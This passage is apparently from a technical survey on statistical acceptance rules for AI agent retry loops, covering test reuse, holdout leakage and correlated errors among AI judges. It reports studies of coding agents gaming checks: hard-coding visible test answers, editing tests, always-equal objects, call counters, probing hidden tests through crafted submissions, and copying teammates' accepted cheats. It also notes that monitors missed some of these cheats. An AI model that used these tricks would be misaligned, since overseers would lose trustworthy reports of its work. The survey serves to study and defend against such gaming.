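Other calibrated stopping rules from 2025 and 2026 give similar guarantees for different errors. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) limits the share of released outputs that fail a verifier. Its main example is a hospital whose model answers clinical questions and is updated every week. A contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail a rule-based check of details such as dosages. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds to test whether answers above that threshold fail too often. It then uses the most permissive threshold with enough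 evidence in its favor.

The guarantee holds at all times for one hospital's sequence of answers, with a margin that shrinks as more answers are released and an allowance for drift. This is close to measure (c), the share of accepted work that is wrong, and it doesn't require exchangeability. But Khosravi and Huo define a failure by the verifier's verdict, so a wrong answer that passes the check counts as a success. If a retry loop's main problem is false passes, the method would need verdicts from a more reliable source, such as later audits of accepted work.

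Several rules determine when a reasoning model should stop thinking. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) lets a user set a target error rate, such as how often answers are wrong when reasoning is cut short. It also abstains by stopping when a problem looks too hard to solve within the budget. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Learn-then-Test, like E-valuator, keeps the error rate below a target with a stated confidence over random draws of the calibration sample. Conformal risk control limits only the expected error.

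In *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) use an e-process to limit the chance of stopping too early. They measure how much more probability the full model assigns to its own text than a deliberately weakened version does, and stop when the accumulated difference is large enough. They state that their guarantee covers the amount of information, not whether the answer is right. Between 13% and 23% of the answers with enough information were wrong, and 10.9% were still wrong after they added a simple correctness check.

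## Feedback to the agent and reused tests

Feedback can invalidate thresholds calibrated on past failures, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee for fresh checks, which holds for any program the agent could write. That guarantee weakens if the agent learns about tests that the loop will use again. Most loops reuse tests because a project usually has one test suite, which the agent reruns after every edit.

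### Counting what the agent could have learned

Suppose a loop draws 100 random tests before the run, hides them from the agent and uses them for every candidate. It accepts the first candidate that passes them all. As before, a wrong program fails on at least 10% of inputs, so any particular wrong program passes all 100 tests with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266.

If the agent learns only "fail" after each rejection, its candidates don't depend on the tests. If we hold the agent's random choices fixed, the first candidate is a particular program, the second is whatever the agent writes after one "fail", and so on. This list is set before the loop draws any tests, and the tests determine only where the run stops. The probability that one of the first n programs is wrong and passes is therefore at most n × 0.0000266, so a 1% budget covers 376 candidates. Equal shares with 100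 fresh tests per candidate give the same number, so a fixed suite is as safe as fresh tests as long as a rejection reveals nothing else.

If the agent also learns which test failed first, there are 100 possible messages after the first rejection. The second candidate could be any of 100 programs, and the tests now influence which one the agent writes. A bound that holds for every agent has to count all 100, and then 10,000 possible third candidates. For n candidates it is

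(1 + 100 + 100² + … + 100ⁿ⁻¹) × 0.0000266,

which is 0.27% for two candidates and 27% for three. The 1% budget covers only two.

| Feedback after each rejection | Candidates covered with 100 tests | Candidates covered with 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only "fail" | 376 | about 14 million |
| Whether the best candidate so far has passed a quarter, half or three quarters of the tests | 8 | 134 |
| Which test failed first | 2 | 4 |

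The feedback in the second row loosens the bound less than naming a test does, because the best result so far can never fall. After seven rejections there are only 120 possible histories, compared with 100⁷ when each message names a test. Reporting the exact number of tests passed allows as many messages as naming the first failure, so it loosens the bound by the same amount.

Adding tests lets the loop give the agent more feedback. With a suite of about 200 tests, naming one of them multiplies the number of histories by 200, and about 50 extra tests offset this. To cover ten candidates, the loop needs 66 tests if it returns only "fail", but 589 if it names the first failed test every time. It can also name tests only some of the time. With 200 tests, it could name the first failure after each of the first two rejections and return only "fail" from then on, and the budget would still cover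 about 350 more candidates. Showing the agent those two tests in full would reduce this to about 290, because only the other 198 would stay hidden.

These figures are upper bounds. With three candidates, the chance that an agent gets a wrong program accepted is at most 27%. The chance may be much lower for an agent that uses an error message to find and fix a real bug.

But some agents could defeat a reused suite. Suppose each rejection shows the failing input, and the agent adds a special case that returns the right answer for that input alone. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs fails about ten of the 100 tests. After about ten such patches, it passes them all but is still wrong on almost 10% of inputs. Hiding the inputs but giving the number of the failed test wouldn't stop a determined agent. It could submit a program that is deliberately wrong on half of all inputs and see whether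 test 1 fails, which shows which half contains that test's input. Each further submission can halve the remaining possibilities, so finding a 64-bit input takes about 64 submissions per test.

Feedback can also leak by accident. If the suite stops at the first failure, the time it takes to return "fail" indicates roughly which test failed.

### The reusable holdout

Data analysts face the same problem when they repeatedly test their conclusions on the same holdout set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the counting argument in general form. If there are H possible histories, and each one, fixed in advance, would lead to a bad outcome with probability at most β, then the probability of a bad outcome is at most Hβ. Feedback that fits into k bits allows at most 2ᵏ histories.

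They also simulated how an honest analyst can go wrong. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes of noise and a random label. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier is right on more than 63% of the holdout examples, because the analyst has already used them to choose the attributes.

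Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst must query the holdout set. The analyst asks about a quantity such as a classifier's accuracy. If its values on the training and holdout sets are close, Thresholdout returns the training value, so the analyst learns little about the holdout set beyond that agreement. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one unit from an overfitting budget. It stops answering when this budget runs out. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here it limits how much any single example can influence what the analyst learns. In the simulation, Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points. When 20 of the attributes carried information, the analyst still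 found a good classifier.

Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples to guarantee errors of at most 10 points with 95% confidence on 1,000 questions, with an overfitting budget of ten. About 530 would be enough if the analyst chose all the questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation than the theorem requires.

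A second algorithm in the paper, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions and limits how often the answer may be "yes". It is closer to a retry loop than the first algorithm is. A loop that reports only "fail" is the simplest case, because the one informative answer, acceptance, ends the run.

Agents that improve themselves continue after an acceptance, so their histories branch at each decision. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, a method for such agents when they reuse a benchmark. With REUSE, the agent learns only whether each change was accepted, and the error budget is divided among all possible histories of decisions. In the example with 100 tests, the number of histories would double with each candidate, and a 1% error budget would cover eight candidates instead of 376.

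### The Ladder

In machine-learning competitions, contestants submit predictions and see their score on hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the public ranking. A contestant submits k sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses beat chance on the n hidden labels by an amount proportional to √(k/n), but they are no better than chance on other data.

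Their Ladder mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few possible histories of displayed scores. The largest error then grows only as the cube root of log(k)/n. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. The drawback is that contestants learn nothing from small improvements or failed experiments. The second row of the table above is a Ladder for a test suite.

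*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adapts the mechanism to agents that do machine-learning research. The agent learns only whether its latest model beat the best one so far, which is one bit per attempt. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker made 8,000 queries to a scoring set of 200 items. When it received exact scores, it inflated its result by 3.24 units, about twice the paper's limit of 1.64. Scoring on fresh subsamples reduced the inflation to 1.37, and rounding the scores or using a Ladder eliminated it.

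The Ladder is weaker if one contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise if several agents worked on a task in parallel, submitted to one hidden suite and shared what they learned.

In practice, reusing benchmarks has often done less harm than the worst case allows. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* cites studies from 2019 and 2026 that found this. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest that used an ordinary leaderboard. Their explanation is that contestants who only check whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

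This explanation doesn't apply to a coding agent that reads error messages. A contestant sees one number summarizing thousands of labels, but the agent often sees the exact input and the expected output, and can write code for that case alone.

### Agents that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agents could see and rerun an average of 59 tests, each covering a single feature, while an average of 93 hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query.

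Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43–48 percentage points under each of three search methods. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up answers in this table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method still chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

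Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Because the hidden tests are harder, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates doesn't measure only adaptation to the visible tests. A first draft written without feedback might fail the hidden tests too.

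In an earlier study in the appendix to *SpecBench*, three models from late 2025 tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. They saw only how fast each piece ran in isolation, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This rise doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because more steps give the agent more chances of a lucky result as well as more chances to build on whatever scored well. Asking the models to review their own work for exploits lowered the share of false gains from 78.5% to about 60% in two settings but didn't help in two others. On a second set of tasks, one version of this review raised the share of false gains from 44% to 65%.

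Hidden tests may help less when agents cheat openly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used competition problems on which agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A model judge detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A judge that looks for signs of cheating would probably be less useful against the more common failures in *SpecBench*, in which the agent tried to solve the task and fell short.

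### How earlier attempts change later ones

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives direct evidence that what an agent has seen changes the kind of candidate it writes. The 17 preregistered experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program always fails. The instructions forbade special cases for test inputs and told agents to abort if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

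When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One experiment presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, which is closer to a single agent's retry loop. There, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate.

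In a retry loop, however, acceptance ends the run, so the agent mostly sees rejected work. Seeing rejected cheats also leads agents to cheat, though less often than seeing accepted ones. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Honest failures increased cheating too, from none with an empty record to 14% of agents when they saw six honest programs that had failed the faulty test.

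The habit could carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore remove much of the effect.

These rates depend strongly on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tasks were unusual because no program could pass without cheating. But the experiments show that the same model with the same instructions can produce very different candidates depending on its history, so a false-pass rate measured on first drafts may be far too low for later ones.

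### Hidden tests, coarser feedback and new tests

One remedy is to let the agent repair its work against visible tests but decide acceptance with hidden ones, like those Cho and Sun used for grading. The agent sees only "fail" if a candidate doesn't pass the hidden tests. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that other agents don't see a successful cheat marked as accepted.

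Withholding information makes repair harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, false passes fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored most of that performance and prevented agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special cases for them. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks only from 80% to 83%, and it also increased false passes.

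Hidden tests can also share a weakness with the visible ones. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose prompts and tools another agent had tuned to a benchmark. On 21 hidden software tasks, one tuned version solved 8.57 percentage points more than the original. When they changed only the formatting of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool outputs, the gain fell to 3.81 points. That difference is one task in 21, which is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it shows how tuning to a format could look like skill. Their method, which also searches for such format changes during tuning, kept 10.48 points of an 11.43-point gain.

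If the loop can generate random tests, it can give the agent useful feedback without sacrificing safety. After each rejection, it can show the agent every test it has used, in full, and draw new ones for the next candidate. The agent can then repair its work as quickly as with an open test suite. The used tests serve only for screening from then on. With shares of 1/(k(k+1)), nine wrong candidates use at most 90 fresh tests on average, and a correct tenth candidate uses 89. If the loop instead used a fixed suite and reported the first failure after every rejection, it would need 589 tests to cover ten candidates and would give the agent less information.

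When tests are scarce, the loop can keep them in sealed batches. Suppose it has 300 random tests in three batches of 100. It checks candidates against the first batch and tells the agent only that a candidate failed. If the agent gets stuck, the loop reveals the whole batch and moves on to the second, which the agent still knows nothing about. A 1% budget covers 376 candidates across the three batches, and the agent gets two complete sets of failures to study. Zhu and colleagues similarly use new tasks to confirm the results of each round and keep a final set that they use only once.

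These numbers hold only if the loop draws its tests at random from a known distribution. A handwritten hidden suite can still catch many errors, but its rate of false passes has no proven limit.

Some tests can't be kept secret, for example when agents work on public software whose tests are already online. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading models searching for better programs exploit test configurations they can see, even when their instructions don't suggest it. The loop should use such tests only for screening, however well the agent does on them.

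### When the agent can change the verifier

No acceptance rule works if the agent can alter the verifier. The false-pass rate is then effectively 100%, and further checks only repeat the altered verdict.

The most direct way to get a false pass is to edit the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, this accounted for more than 79% of the false passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory version of the software tasks, although the instructions forbade it. Other methods leave the test files untouched. GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object that was equal to any text it was compared with, so one value satisfied two tests that expected different strings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter that made a function return a different answer on its second call.

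Read-only test files stop the edits but not these other methods, because the candidate's code runs inside the test and can influence the comparison. A safer verifier runs the candidate in a separate process, receives its outputs as plain data and compares them where the candidate's code can't reach. Restarting that process for each test would also defeat a call counter in the candidate's code. The agent must not have access to the random seed for future tests, the stored evidence or the counter that determines each candidate's share of the error budget.

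Monitoring can catch some of the cheating that gets past the tests. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to read transcripts and detect cheating. The models found 86–89% of cases on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. Some agents had justified their changes as backward compatibility, and the monitoring models accepted this explanation.

If the agent still alters the verifier in at most a fraction t of runs, the probability of a false acceptance is at most α + t. With α = 1% and t = 5%, the limit is 6%, and stricter thresholds can reduce only the 1%.

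## Blind spots shared by repeated checks

Even a verifier that nobody has tampered with can pass the same wrong candidate every time. A deterministic test that passes a wrong candidate once will pass it again on every rerun. A model acting as judge may change its verdict from one call to the next, but if it can't recognize a certain kind of error, it will miss that error on every call. Five passes from the same judge may therefore not be five independent pieces of evidence.

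### Why further passes add so little

Let U be the probability that a particular wrong candidate passes one check, which differs between candidates. If the checks of one candidate are independent given its U, the candidate passes all t checks with probability Uᵗ. For a randomly chosen wrong candidate, this probability is the average, E[Uᵗ].

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* uses fᵗ in its formula for t unanimous checks, where f is the average of U. With more than one check, fᵗ equals E[Uᵗ] only if every wrong candidate has the same U. Otherwise E[Uᵗ] is larger and may not shrink geometrically as t grows.

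Suppose 5% of wrong candidates contain an error that the verifier cannot detect, and the rest pass each check 30% of the time. One check then passes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 33.5% of wrong candidates. A loop that treats the checks as independent multiplies its evidence by 1/0.335, or 2.99, at each pass. After five passes the evidence is 237, which implies an error probability of 0.42%. The true probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3⁵, or 5.2%.

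| Passes in a row | Probability for a wrong candidate, assuming independence | True probability | Chance that the next check also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 13.6% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 7.6% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 5.2% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 5.0% | over 99.9% |

The calculation goes wrong at the second check. The invisible error is present in 5% of all wrong candidates, but in 14.9% of those that pass the first check. A wrong candidate that has passed once therefore has a 40.4% chance of passing again, not 33.5%. Ville's inequality requires each factor to average at most 1 given the history, but the second factor averages 0.404 × 2.99 = 1.21. The excess grows with each pass, and the product of all five factors averages 12.4 for wrong candidates.

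If these rates were known, the loop could treat five passes as a single check with a false-pass rate of 5.2%, which gives evidence of 19.1. With more passes, the evidence approaches 20 but never reaches it.

### The false-pass floor

As the number of checks grows, E[Uᵗ] falls toward the false-pass floor, the share of wrong candidates that always pass. In the example, this floor is 5%. On a task the agent can't solve, ten independent candidates then lead to a false acceptance with probability at least 40% (the earlier figure for f = 0.05), however many times the loop checks each one.

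Dividing the error budget doesn't change this. With a budget of 1%, a share of 1/(k(k+1)) for the kth candidate and a factor of 2.99 per pass, the first candidate needs five passes and the tenth needs nine. The stricter thresholds stop nearly all the visible errors, but the probability of a false acceptance within ten wrong candidates is still about 40%, because a candidate with an invisible error passes all nine checks just as it passes five. If correct candidates also always pass, any threshold that stops the invisible errors stops all correct work too.

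The search also concentrates the invisible errors, so that after five passes, 96% of the remaining wrong candidates contain one. An agent that repairs whatever the verifier reports may concentrate them even faster, because it removes visible errors from later drafts but leaves the invisible ones. The floor for those drafts can then be well above the 5% measured on first drafts.

On tasks the agent can solve, too many checks can make accepted work less reliable. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, correct ones pass each check 90% of the time, and the loop requires every check to pass. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is 27% with one check, 8.1% with four and 12.5% with ten. After the fourth check, few errors that the checks can detect remain, but each further check still rejects a tenth of the remaining correct candidates.

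The remaining options are to limit the number of candidates or to abstain.

### How often judges repeat their own errors

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 answers ten times, with random variation in its output. On the main set of questions, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

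This correlation, ρ, determines how much evidence a second pass adds. If a judge passes a share f of wrong answers, a wrong answer that has passed once passes again with probability f + (1 − f)ρ. With f = 10%, this probability is 55% at the lowest correlation measured and 94% at the highest.

Zhang and Martinez model U with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. No wrong answer is certain to pass in this model, so E[Uᵗ] falls towards zero as checks are added, but very slowly. With f = 10% and ρ = 0.7, a wrong answer passes five checks with probability 5.0% and ten with probability 3.8%. Reducing the probability to 1% takes about 300 checks, compared with two if the checks were independent. When they fitted a model that assumed independence, its 95% interval for the false-pass rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. The judges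 had at most 32 billion parameters, and extended reasoning was turned off where possible, so current judges may behave differently.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides similar evidence for AI code reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 agent-written Django patches at low, medium and high effort, and could read the code and run their own tests. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a check against the official fix. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort level.

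Opus accepted 37 of the wrong patches at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 at high. Of these, 24 passed at both medium and high effort, whereas only about 12 would have passed both if the errors were independent. Both settings also accepted the same 33 of the 35 correct patches. A pass at high effort therefore multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 2.07, and a pass at both settings multiplies them by 2.16, compared with 4.14 if the errors were independent. When Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort, no verdict changed, though a sample this small can't rule out that up to 16% of verdicts would change.

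Some of these false passes may not be errors. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behavior that the stronger test checks. Remembering the official fix may also contribute to false passes. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where it seemed to rely on this memory, compared with 46% in the others, but harder patches could also explain the difference.

### Errors that different models share

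A second model adds more evidence than a second call to the first only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that solves the problem itself passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

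Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

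More recent judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the usual formula the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

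Many judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

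Verifiers with different designs may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, when 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Larger models from the same vendors also repeated these errors. Part of the overlap could come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed but none of the models applied.

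In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and all 15 further samples. Larger models made these errors about as often as smaller ones, although they made far fewer of the less consistent errors. But when Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This figure is more hopeful than Kim and colleagues' but doesn't contradict it, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted those that the second model got right.

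### Judges that favor their own family

Many loops use the same model, or two from one company, to write candidates and to judge them. Such a judge may favor the candidates as well as make the same errors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges also favored answers from their own model family about as much as they favored their own, though the family figure includes their own answers.

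The preference varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, and the Llama and Mistral models didn't favor their families. Among models that judge images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. These studies measure scores and rankings, so they don't show how much a shared family raises the false-pass floor.

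Self-review can still be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), it had opposite results for two coding agents, and only Codex with GPT-5.5 seemed to leave many errors that a second pass could catch. Claude Opus 4.7 had probably already checked its drafts more thoroughly, so the remaining errors were mostly ones that its own checks miss.

### Using different verifiers

Repeating a check is worthwhile as long as visible errors remain. In the example, running five checks instead of one reduces false passes from 33.5% to 5.2%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria each improve a verifier. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) combined several readings of the same code and flagged anything that at least one of them flagged, but some errors recurred across readings.

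A second verifier lowers the floor only if it has different blind spots from the first. If it also misses 9.6% of the errors the first can't detect, the floor falls from 5% to 0.48%, and the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong candidates is about 5%. If it misses 60% of them, the floor falls only to 3%.

Choosing very different models can mean including weaker ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% of the three frontier models from different companies. On a second dataset, about response safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. If a loop requires every judge to pass a candidate, adding a weak judge also makes the loop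 reject more correct work.

Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Later work traced many common failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Different judges that read the same unclear bug report have the same problem. But a later study found that voting can still improve reliability when failures aren't independent.

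### Running the code

Some errors are much easier to find by running the code than by reading it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a Django patch that was supposed to accept only True and False. It tested whether a value was "in (True, False)", which also lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 and True as equal. A small Llama model read the patch five times and accepted it every time.

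When the same model also received a list of automatic warnings, one of which mentioned this problem, it rejected the patch all five times. But with such warnings it also rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches, so its correct rejection of this patch was weak evidence.

A test that submits the number 1 exposes the error however many judges missed it, but someone has to think of that input or generate it. The Claude reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment could also run code, yet they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and its effort level. Fresh random tests have a proven limit on how often they pass a wrong program, but only if the program fails often enough on the inputs the tests draw.

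### Auditing a random sample

People can estimate the floor by examining a random sample of candidates with a slower, more reliable method and counting how many of the wrong ones passed all the checks. If none of m wrong candidates passed, the joint false-pass rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 wrong candidates with no false passes.

The budget rule would require much larger samples. With a total budget of 1%, the first candidate's share is 0.5%, which takes about 600 wrong candidates to check, and the tenth's is 0.009%, which takes about 33,000. A larger sample can't lower the floor. If five out of 100 wrong candidates pass every check, the 95% interval for the joint rate runs from 1.6% to 11%, so a loop with a 1% budget shouldn't rely on those checks. The result applies only to candidates like those in the sample, as with any threshold calibrated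 on past work.

The audit sample has to be random, because an error that every verifier misses causes no disagreement and wouldn't be found by auditing only the candidates on which verifiers disagree. A low average correlation between judges doesn't rule out a shared blind spot either. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot shared by some of their judges. As it grew, the majority vote became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. An audit should therefore count how often verifiers pass the same wrong candidate.

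Auditing some candidates can't show which of the others are wrong. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points for judges that did better than chance, but the estimates for individual answers didn't improve. They chose a labeled sample whose share of correct answers was close to the overall share, so a purely random sample of the same size would help less.

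### Averaging dependent e-values

If the dependence between checks is unknown, a loop can average their e-values instead of multiplying them. Suppose E₁ to E_K are e-values for the same null hypothesis. Each has an average of at most 1 when the candidate is wrong, so

(E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K) / K

also has an average of at most 1, whatever the dependence. *E-values* (2019) proves that no other rule that treats the e-values alike and allows any dependence does essentially better.

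In the example, each pass gives an e-value of 2.99, so the average after five passes is still 2.99. That average is valid, but far below the 100 needed to accept a single candidate with a 1% error limit. An average can't exceed its largest term, so averaging weak passes never produces strong evidence. Averaging is more useful when the loop has several verifiers and it's unclear beforehand which will be informative. If one gives an e-value of 300 and another gives 1, the average is 150.5, which is enough to accept. Picking the larger value after seeing both would not be valid.

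*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a rule that accepts slightly more candidates. The loop draws a random number V between 0 and 1 and accepts if the average is at least V/α. With an average of 2.99 and α = 1%, it accepts 3% of the candidates that pass all five checks. This keeps false acceptances at 0.16% but rejects 97% of the correct candidates. The loop may draw V only once per candidate, since otherwise it could redraw until V was low enough to accept.

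Multiplying evidence remains valid when the next check's chance of passing a wrong candidate has a limit that holds whatever the earlier verdicts were. Fresh random tests meet this condition, so a loop can multiply one judge's e-value by the evidence from those tests. In the earlier example, where wrong programs fail at least 10% of random tests, the first candidate needed to pass 51 tests. If the judge passes at most 33.5% of wrong candidates given the run so far, one pass from the judge reduces the number of tests to 40. Even if the exact rates in this section's example were known and the loop queried the judge a hundred times, the judge's total evidence would stay below 20, and the program would still need to pass 22 fresh tests.
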